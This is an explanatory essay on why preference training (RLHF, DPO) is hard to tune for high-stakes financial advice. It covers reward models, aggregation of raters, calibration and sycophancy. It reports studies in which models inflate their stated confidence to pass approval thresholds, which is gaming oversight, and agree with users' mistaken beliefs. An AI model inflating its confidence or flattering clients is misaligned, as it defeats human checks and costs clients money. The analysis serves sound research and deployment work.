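# Why general-purpose RLHF is hard to tune for high-stakes advice, and what can be corrected in deployment

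## How preference training works and what an advisory service needs from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and credited the method, and developers have since used some version of it to train most leading assistants. These assistants take every kind of request, from wedding speeches to broken code, and the training favours answers that people like across all of them.

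Some firms build advisory services on the same models. A client who asks such a service whether to cash in a pension may well act on the answer, and bears the loss if it is wrong. The answer people like is often also the one that serves the client. When the two differ, much of the reason is the specific objective that the training optimises.

### From raw text to a reward model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer (the company that trains the model) adjusts the model's weights, its billions of numerical parameters, so that it predicts each next token in an enormous body of text as well as it can. A token is a word or piece of a word. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) points out that this text includes financial journalism, analyst commentary, earnings calls and investment forums, and that the model picks up the systematic biases of this writing along with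 the facts.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", its output starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, returns two sentences with Bush's name and dates in office.

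Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues next-token training on them, counting only errors in the answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, with about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

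Next, the developer collects comparisons by showing labellers a prompt with several answers and asking which is better, since judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to do all the labelling, and the comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. Of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% were requests to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for brainstorming. The list of categories did not include advice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this process aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

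To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden score r, and the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people choose A about 73% of the time. They split evenly when the scores are equal and choose A about 95% of the time when it leads by 3. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because only the gap between them matters.

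The reward model estimates these scores. The developer takes a language model, usually the one from the fine-tuning stage, and adds a layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all comparisons. A pair contributes 0.31 to this loss if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

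*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the assumption limits RLHF to preferences that one number per answer can express and that are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The single number also covers the whole answer, so five good paragraphs and one wrong tax rate receive one combined score.

### What the optimisation aims at

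Only now does the developer train the assistant on the preferences. The model generates answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 in the InstructGPT work), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, the aim is to

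maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. The policy π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and E is the average over prompts and the answers π generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from that copy. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the answers π generates, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

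Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model because the reward model is accurate only for the kind of answers it was trained on. A policy that moves too far will find answers that score highly but have little merit. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

This objective has an exact solution:

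π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. If we write the KL term as an average over π's answers, divide the whole objective by β, and collect terms, we get log Z(x) minus the divergence between π and the right-hand side above. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the best policy is the one that makes this divergence zero.

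The optimum therefore reweights the reference model's answers, so an answer that the reference model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Real training only approaches this optimum. In an invented example, the reference model gives a cautious answer with probability 0.8 and a confident one with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores the confident answer one point higher. The confident answer's probability rises to 29% with β = 2, 65% with β = 0.5, and nearly 100% with β = 0.1. A one-point gap means that 27% of judgements still favoured the cautious answer. Whether the trained model ever produces that answer depends on β, which does not measure which judgements were right.

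Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to train without a separate reward model. Solving it for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and Z(x) cancels when you subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A developer can then train the policy directly on the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimisation, keeps the same objective.

Preference training can improve accuracy as well as style, to the extent that labellers notice accuracy and reward it. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, the InstructGPT model made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

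### How post-training has changed

Developers have added to this recipe since 2022, and those with the most complex models no longer publish it in full. Models now do much of the judging that people used to do. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, a model compares answers against written principles. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a model's, and suggests as a rule of thumb that human judgements are noisier but less biased. For mathematics and code, developers often use no preferences at all, because a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stresses that such rewards depend on a verifiable ground truth. Where there is none, a judge model can grade the answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combine the grades into one number, though *A Cheap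 Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that the results then depend heavily on the quality of the judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than either alone. Some recent recipes also train separate specialists, nine of them for Kimi K3, and then train one final model to match them all.

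A single piece of financial advice can include both checkable and uncheckable claims. The tax due on a withdrawal can be calculated, so a developer could reward the model for getting it right. There is no answer key at training time for whether a particular client should make the withdrawal this year, so the reward for that part still depends on how good the answer looks to a person or a model.

### Who controls what

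The developer controls the weights, and with them everything described so far. The deployer is the firm that builds the advisory service, usually without access to those weights. Gao and colleagues note that practitioners typically get the finished chat model but not the pretraining text or the preference data.

The deployer can still control what surrounds the model, including the system prompt. Each message has a system, user or assistant role. The system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation, although some model developers place their own higher-level instructions above it. Software then joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers between the roles. The system prompt therefore gives the model more text to condition on but doesn't change its weights, which affects how much the prompt can correct.

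The deployer also chooses which tools the model can use. To use one, the model outputs a structured request, such as the name of a pension calculator with the client's age and balance. The deployer's software runs the calculator and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The deployer can then check the model's answer before the client reads it, and block it or send it to a human adviser.

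Deployers can also fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and modify. Gao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, for a few hundred dollars of computing. A deployment-time correction is any change a deployer makes to a released model's behaviour or outputs, from a new system prompt to new weights.

The user controls the question, including what it leaves out. A client who forgets to mention a second pension changes the right answer without anyone knowing. But the deployer has a record of its own cases and, over time, their outcomes, which the developer generally lacks.

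### What an advisory service needs

Suppose a 58-year-old client asks whether to withdraw a lump sum from her pension. The answer must get the facts right, including the age at which she can withdraw and the tax she will owe. It must also suit her circumstances, because her debts, her other income and how long the money must last can each reverse the recommendation. An answer that would please most people who ask that question may therefore be a bad one for her.

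Chatbots make mistakes on money questions, so the service also needs some sign of when a mistake is likely, which an answer's politeness and organisation don't provide. When a mistake would be expensive, the service should pass the case to a person instead of guessing. Suppose a human check costs £150 and a wrong answer costs the client £6,000. The check is worth its cost whenever the chance of error exceeds 2.5%. If the model reports 99% confidence on answers that are right 93% of the time, the service will skip the check and accept an expected loss of £420 to save £150.

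Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that such misplaced confidence can lead to poor decisions in high-stakes settings, and that preference alignment often makes the misplaced confidence worse. They also describe how to measure confidence in free-form answers, which have no fixed list of options to assign probabilities to. The deployer asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates each group's share of the total. If 14 answers out of 20 recommend leaving the pension alone, the confidence in that recommendation is 70%. A deployer can also ask the model for a percentage. With either method, the deployer has to compare the figures with outcomes to find out whether they are accurate.

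Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model states 80% confidence in each of 50 statements and 40 are true, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a weighted average of these gaps. Each gap is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy within a band of answers with similar stated confidence, and its weight is the band's share of all answers. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 22 of the second (55%), the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

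The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each forecast probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Forecasts of 0.9 for an event that happened, and of 0.7 and 0.2 for events that did not, give (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

A deployer needs both ECE and the Brier score, because a model with a low ECE can still give useless forecasts. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. Another model, on the same cases, assigns 90% to half of its answers and 30% to the rest, and is right at those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.15, and only with this model can a deployer use the confidence figures to decide which half of the cases to send to a human adviser.

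## Why pairwise preferences leave out the cost of an error

The comparisons used to train a reward model record which answer a rater preferred, but not how much either answer would have helped or harmed someone who acted on it. This hardly matters for most requests to a general-purpose assistant, such as writing a wedding speech, because a poor answer does little harm. It matters more for a tax question, where acting on the worse of two answers can cost the user thousands of pounds.

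### One vote, whatever the stakes

Take a client who asks whether she can move money between two pensions without a tax charge. The figures here are illustrative. Answer A is a confident yes. Answers like it are right 95% of the time, and then save the client £100 in fees. The other 5% of the time she faces a charge and loses £10,000. Answer B tells her to check with the provider first, and is worth £0. On average, A is worth

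0.95 × £100 − 0.05 × £10,000 = −£405

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, which is reasonable because A answers the question and is nearly always right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.85 / β), a factor of about 4,800 when β = 0.1. A model that initially gave answer A 1% of the time would give it 98% of the time at that optimum.

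How sure should the service be before it gives answer A? Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it is not. Answering is worth pG − (1 − p)L and checking is worth nothing, so answering pays when pG ≥ (1 − p)L. Rearranged, the rule is to answer only if

p ≥ L / (L + G)

Here the threshold is 10,000 / 10,100, or 99%, and answer A falls four percentage points short. If checking costs the client £150, answering only needs an expected value above −£150. The threshold then drops to (10,000 − 150) / 10,100, or 97.5%, which A still doesn't reach.

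If a mistake costs £500 instead, A is worth £70 on average, the threshold is 83%, and the service should give the confident answer. But raters see the same two texts, with no mention of the cost, so they have no reason to vote differently. The split stays at 70 to 30 and the reward gap stays at 0.85.

The reward gap between two answers therefore depends on how consistently raters prefer one, not on how much better it is. The gap is large when nearly every rater finds one answer very slightly nicer, but it is zero when raters split evenly between answers about a decision that could ruin someone.

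Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that relies only on such comparisons can reliably find the model people would most prefer. Training involves trade-offs between prompts, such as fixing a factual error on one or improving the style on another, and the comparisons don't show which improvement is worth more. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay for a response. They collected 25,000 of these judgements, and models trained with them did better on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than models trained on comparisons alone. The prices show how strong each preference is, but they are the rater's own estimates, and a rater who hasn't noticed the possible tax charge will not deduct it.

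### Raters judge the text before anyone knows the outcome

A rater compares two answers in a few minutes, but the consequences of a pension decision can take decades to appear. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that raters tend to rely on simplified, often short-sighted reasoning and may neglect long-term consequences. They also point to evidence that people disproportionately favour immediate rewards over delayed ones. Both habits could well lead raters to prefer advice to take a lump sum now.

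Showing raters what happened to each client before asking for a preference helps only if the developer also records the amounts gained or lost. Without those amounts, it makes the pension example worse. A turned out to be right in 95% of cases, so 95% of the informed raters prefer it. The reward gap in A's favour rises from 0.85 to 2.94, although A still loses £405 on average, because each rater's preference counts equally whether they saw a client lose £10,000 or save £100.

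### One score for people in different circumstances

Raters also differ from one another, usually in ways the reward model has no data on. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's age, mood or reading of the instructions. In the paper's example, a college-admissions assistant learns from mostly high-income students to stop mentioning a grant for low-income students. The shorter answers are slightly better for the majority but omit the information that low-income students most need.

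"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that standard preference learning combines these hidden differences by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is, up to a rescaling, the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers in the pool. If data is unlimited and every pair is equally common, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count.

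In an invented example, raters compare three answers to the question of where to keep pension savings. 60% of the raters are young and 40% are retired, and each prefers whichever answer would leave them better off.

| Advice | Young investor | Retired investor | Average over raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in shares | +£300 | −£1,000 | −£220 |
| Half shares, half bonds | +£200 | +£100 | +£160 |
| All in cash | £0 | £0 | £0 |

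If the developer compares only shares and the mixed portfolio, shares win 60% of the votes and get the higher score, although they are worth £380 less on average. Adding cash to the pool moves the mixed portfolio into first place, although no rater has changed their mind. Shares beat each of the other answers 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.6, while the mixed portfolio beats shares 40% of the time and cash 100% of the time, for a count of 0.7. Cash has a count of 0.2, far below shares, which lose a retired investor £1,000.

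More data does not remove this sensitivity to the pool of answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. In that analysis, modestly changing how often each alternative appeared in the comparisons changed which response ranked first.

Large losses count for so little because the Borda count uses each answer's rank for a given person instead of its value. For the retired investor, shares come last at −£1,000 and would also come last at −£10. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking agrees with the ranking by average value if, roughly, the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Careless clicking may meet this condition, but investment advice does not, since cash has the same value for both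 investors in the table and the value of shares differs by £1,300. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the ranking by average value in every case. They warn, too, that using the average can give a few people with extreme preferences a dangerous amount of influence.

They propose having the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread reveals disagreement between raters. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving one. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful response fell from 68% to 66%. In the table's example, this scoring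 method would count against recommending shares, because the distribution would include the retired raters' low scores. It would not help with the tax charge if every rater had missed it, because the raters would not disagree.

### Experts, rubrics and outcomes

Expert raters are better at judging an answer before its outcome is known. A pensions specialist would probably spot the tax charge, and one who also knew its size would choose B. But experts can still be biased. Horter and colleagues note that physicians are known to anchor on a first diagnosis and discount later evidence. Their method uses a language model to estimate how likely each preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and gives suspect preferences less weight. Models trained with it chose the unbiased answer more often, even when three-quarters of the training labels favoured the biased one. Those tests used questions where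 one answer was known to be less biased, but with advice it is often unclear which answer that is. The specialist also still casts a single vote, and has to guess the cost of a mistake if the prompt does not give it.

Rubrics can weight a particular kind of error. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria, 89 of which they used in their experiments. The reward was a weighted sum of the scores. When they changed a weight and fine-tuned three open models on the answers that then scored highest, the models' behaviour shifted as intended. For example, raising the weight on fulfilling requests made answers both more helpful and more harmful. A rubric for financial advice could penalise telling a client to take an irreversible step without checking first.

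This partly accounts for the cost of an error, provided somebody chooses a penalty that matches it. A fixed penalty for each unchecked recommendation would be the same for a £500 mistake as for a £10,000 one, unless the rubric also scored the size of the likely loss. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric gives no direct control over behaviour it omits and does not settle whose priorities to build into it.

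Rewards based on outcomes account for the cost of an error most fully. If the developer rewards the model by the pounds gained or lost, A receives −405 on average and B receives 0, so training favours B. The reward must reflect these amounts, because a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a referral sets L to zero. The break-even threshold is then also zero, and the model does best by always answering.

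For long-term advice, though, the amounts may be known too late to train on, and a good recommendation can lose money in a bad market. Rare losses are also easy to miss. A sample of 20 outcomes for answer A has a 36% chance of containing no errors, which would lead a developer to conclude that A earns £100 every time.

### Rewarding both honesty and independence

A developer could instead train the model to report an honest probability of being right, and each deployer could apply its own break-even threshold. This becomes difficult if the training also rewards the model for acting without human approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model cannot do three things at once: always choose the most useful action, always report its true chance of success, and always get approval to act.

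In their set-up, a model chooses an action whose true chance of success is p and reports a confidence r. An approval rule lets the action through if r reaches a threshold r_min. Using the Brier score for calibration, the model's payoff is

−w_C · (r − p)² + w_A · q(r) · R

Here q(r) is 1 if the rule approves the action and 0 if it doesn't, R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and on acting autonomously. An honest report below the threshold costs nothing in calibration but forfeits the task reward. Inflating the report to r_min costs w_C(r_min − p)² and earns w_A R. The model therefore does better by inflating whenever

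w_A · R > w_C · (r_min − p)²

Answer A has p = 0.95, and the break-even threshold is 0.99. With R = 1, the right-hand side is 0.0016 w_C, so even a very small reward for autonomy makes it worthwhile for the model to claim 99%. Lovén and colleagues show that a deployer can sometimes compensate by raising the threshold, but there is little room to do so above 99%. By their formula, once w_A R exceeds 0.0001 w_C, the model can report 100% for some answers with p below 0.99, and those answers pass any threshold the deployer sets.

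The impossibility claim depends on several assumptions. There must be some tasks on which even the most useful action has a true chance of success below the approval threshold. The scoring rule must be strictly proper, meaning that only reporting the true probability gets the best expected score. Calibration must also hold case by case. Under the usual weaker definition, a model that is right 99% of the time overall could report 99% for everything, count as calibrated, and always get approval, though its reports would be useless for identifying the risky cases. Given these assumptions, the theorem follows almost immediately, because an honest model will not always get approval if its reports sometimes fall below the threshold. The inflation formula is more informative. It also assumes that the model, or the process that trains it, responds to its true chance of success, which the person approving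 the action cannot see.

The trilemma does not apply to ordinary RLHF or direct preference optimisation, because neither includes a calibration score. Lovén and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of models trained with these methods to raters' preference for confident-sounding answers. Their theorem applies when a developer tries to correct that overconfidence by adding a calibration score while still rewarding autonomy.

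They tested the mechanism on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Instead of training the model, they generated up to 32 answers per task, scored each using the known correct answer, and picked the one with the highest payoff. With no reward for passing the threshold, picking the best of 32 answers gave half the Brier score of taking a single answer. Weighting approval four times as heavily as calibration made the score 41% worse than with no such reward. Two other small models showed the same pattern. It is still unknown whether training produces it too.

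Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up full autonomy. A deployer can fix the approval rule in advance, enforce it, and send every case below the threshold to a competent person. Alternatively, a separate critic, trained only on accuracy and not rewarded for approval, can report the confidence. The critic needs as much information about the answer's chance of success as the model that wrote it.

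### Different clients and different deployers

None of this helps with averaging over people unless the training also accounts for who they are. One option is a separate reward model for each group. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the average reward across groups, so the developer needs some information about the raters. Just knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows a partial correction. They conclude that learning the right policy without wasting most of the data requires individual reward models, which take a lot of compute to train and a lot of storage. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers need three-way comparisons, not just two-way ones, when the differences between raters go unrecorded.

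The developer must then decide how to use the separate scores. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would serve one group better without serving another worse. In the table above, recommending shares and recommending the mixed portfolio both qualify, since the first is best for the young investor and the second for the retired one. Someone must still decide how much each group's losses count in order to choose between them.

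When clients give their age in the prompt, it is no longer hidden context, and the model can recommend shares to the young investor and the mixed portfolio to the retired one. This raises the average value from £160 to £220, compared with giving both the same answer. Tailoring answers this way is probably the most practical fix for differences between clients, but it only covers what they disclose. It also requires training data in which raters judged the retired client's answer by her needs rather than their own.

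The cost of an error also varies between deployers. Two firms might build on the same model and receive the pension question from the start of this section in identical words. At one firm, a mistake costs the client £10,000. At the other, clients can reverse a transfer within a month, so a mistake costs £500. The model has a 95% chance of being right at both. The first firm needs it to recommend a check and the second needs it to answer, but the same model with the same input produces the same distribution of answers. If it always answers, the first firm's clients lose an average of £405 per question. If it always recommends a check, the second firm's clients miss out on an average of £70 per question.

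More accurate models would shrink this conflict, and at 99.5% accuracy both firms would want the confident answer. Until then, one release can't serve both firms unless its input includes their costs, however much preference data is added. Lovén and colleagues likewise note that their model leaves out conflicting thresholds among developers, deployers, users and regulators. Deployers could write their costs into the system prompt, which could in principle let a single release apply the right threshold for each firm. Here, the release would have to distinguish answers that are 95% likely to be correct from those that are 99% likely.

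## How preference training affects agreement and confidence

To apply its own threshold, a deployer needs a model that corrects clients when they are wrong and accurately reports how sure it is. Preference training can weaken both abilities. Raters have slight preferences, such as for answers that agree with the user, and training can turn these into frequent behaviour. Researchers have shown fairly well how this happens for agreement, but their findings on confidence are mixed, and even the direction of the error depends on which kind of confidence they measured.

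### From a rater's habit to a model's habit

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the early research on it. Perez and colleagues documented it using test questions written by a language model, and found that it increased with model size. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants. They then looked for its source in existing preference data, and found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

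Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. An agreeable answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. A rater who does share it may think a correct answer is wrong. They conjecture that training produces the most sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because that person's misconceptions then affect both.

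They also calculate how much training amplifies the habit of agreeing. Suppose a client's question shows that she wrongly believes she will owe no tax on a withdrawal. The starting model agrees with her 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another, a model that exactly optimizes the RLHF objective with β = 0.1 agrees with her 76% of the time.

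In general, the rate of agreement changes by

p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where p is the starting rate, m_agree and m_correct are the averages of exp(r / β) over agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the same constant as in the exact solution. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when m_agree is the larger average. The factor p(1 − p) limits the change when the starting model hardly ever agrees. Had it agreed with the client 1% of the time, it would end at 7% with β = 0.1.

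Training can reduce sycophancy even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten corrections are dull, and raters prefer agreement to them 60% of the time. The tenth is so clear that raters prefer it to agreement 99% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But the scores depend on log-odds, and the average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Corrections therefore score higher on average, so training reduces sycophancy.

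Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. An RLHF-trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the supervised version.

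These reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, and optimising against them made the model more truthful on those prompts. But the questions came from general-knowledge benchmarks, and a reward model probably detects a wrong capital city more reliably than a wrong pension rule. If so, it would score the sycophantic answer higher more often when the question asks for advice.

### Reward models that exaggerate the habit

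The calculation above assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, but real reward models can exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

Longer answers usually also contain more information, so ordinary pairs of answers would not isolate these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority judgement with the choices of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

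The reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward model tended to favour features that people mildly disliked. For vagueness and jargon, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

The gap between the reward models' preferences and people's likely comes from the models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one was formatted as a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward jargon even where it adds nothing. Retraining on pairs in which the jargon-filled version always lost weakened the preference for jargon, which supports this explanation. People may also judge a feature more harshly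 when two answers differ in little else, because it stands out more, and this could account for some of the gap.

Sycophancy followed a different pattern. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate, though often in different pairs. The commercial models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Developers now use models for much of the judging, so this preference may matter more than those of human raters. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, but a judge with this preference would make the problem worse. Gaebler and colleagues also found an incentive for sycophancy in a reward they fitted to language models' rankings.

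### The cost of a warm tone

A developer can also increase agreement by training for something else, such as friendliness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, isolated the effect of tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT responses from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, then used the rewrites for supervised fine-tuning of five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings.

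Ibrahim and colleagues then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 7.42 points when the prompt included a sentence about how much was at stake, so a client who mentions that her life savings depend on the answer may get no protection from the added errors.

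Fine-tuning alone does not explain the damage. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a deployer who checked only those tests would miss the problem.

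This is strong evidence that a warm style can make a model less accurate, but only indirect evidence about RLHF, because the training used neither human comparisons nor a reward model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness, which would link this result to RLHF, but they did not test this. Most of their questions also had a known answer, unlike many requests for personal advice. They do report early signs that the warm models affirmed users more often in advice scenarios that did not warrant it.

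### Three kinds of confidence

A model asked whether interest rates will fall this year might answer that there is a 60% chance and that it is fairly sure of this estimate. The 60% is a forecast probability for an event in the world, while "fairly sure" is the model's stated confidence in its own answer. The software generates both statements one token at a time, using token probabilities to pick each token. The token "60" might have had a probability of 0.98, which means only that the model would write "60" nearly every time.

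Each kind can be wrong in a different way. On a multiple-choice question, a deployer can read the token probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence in it. In the interest-rate example, the token probability of 0.98 would be useless because it doesn't measure the chance of a cut or the quality of the estimate.

### Token probabilities

Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, and pretrained models are often reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report made it widely known that later training can undo this calibration, but it did not establish which stage of that training caused the loss.

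*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares versions of the small open model Mistral-7B after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. It measures calibration by the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. The pretrained and supervised versions were better calibrated than the preference-trained version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training caused the miscalibration, at least in this model family. The proposed reason is that the earlier stages train with a proper scoring rule and direct preference optimisation does not.

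*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also isolates the reinforcement learning stage by training a supervised version of Pythia 2.8B against a public reward model. During training, the model's token probabilities become steadily more concentrated on a few options, as expected from the exponential reweighting in the RLHF solution. This shows that the model becomes more confident, but not necessarily overconfident, because concentration is harmful only if accuracy doesn't increase to match.

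Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compares open models with and without instruction tuning on a broad multiple-choice test and finds that the tuned models are overconfident, whichever dataset their developers used. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations of different prompts less diverse, which would hurt calibration on unfamiliar questions.

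Comparing a released base model with its chat version cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of the supervised stage before it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which covers six such pairs, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. Putting the question into the chat format, with its markers for user and assistant, added another 2.74% to ECE without changing the weights. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that Llama 2's chat version is more sensitive to wording than its base version, so two clients who phrase the same question differently are more likely to get different answers.

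Rewarding correct answers instead of preferred ones does not fix overconfidence either. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on questions with checkable answers. The models were overconfident before this training, and reinforcement learning mostly left them that way. On a test of common sense, the largest model started with 80.5% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.168. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 83.8% but only reduced its ECE to 0.148. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers raised accuracy less, to 81.3%, but reduced the ECE to 0.060.

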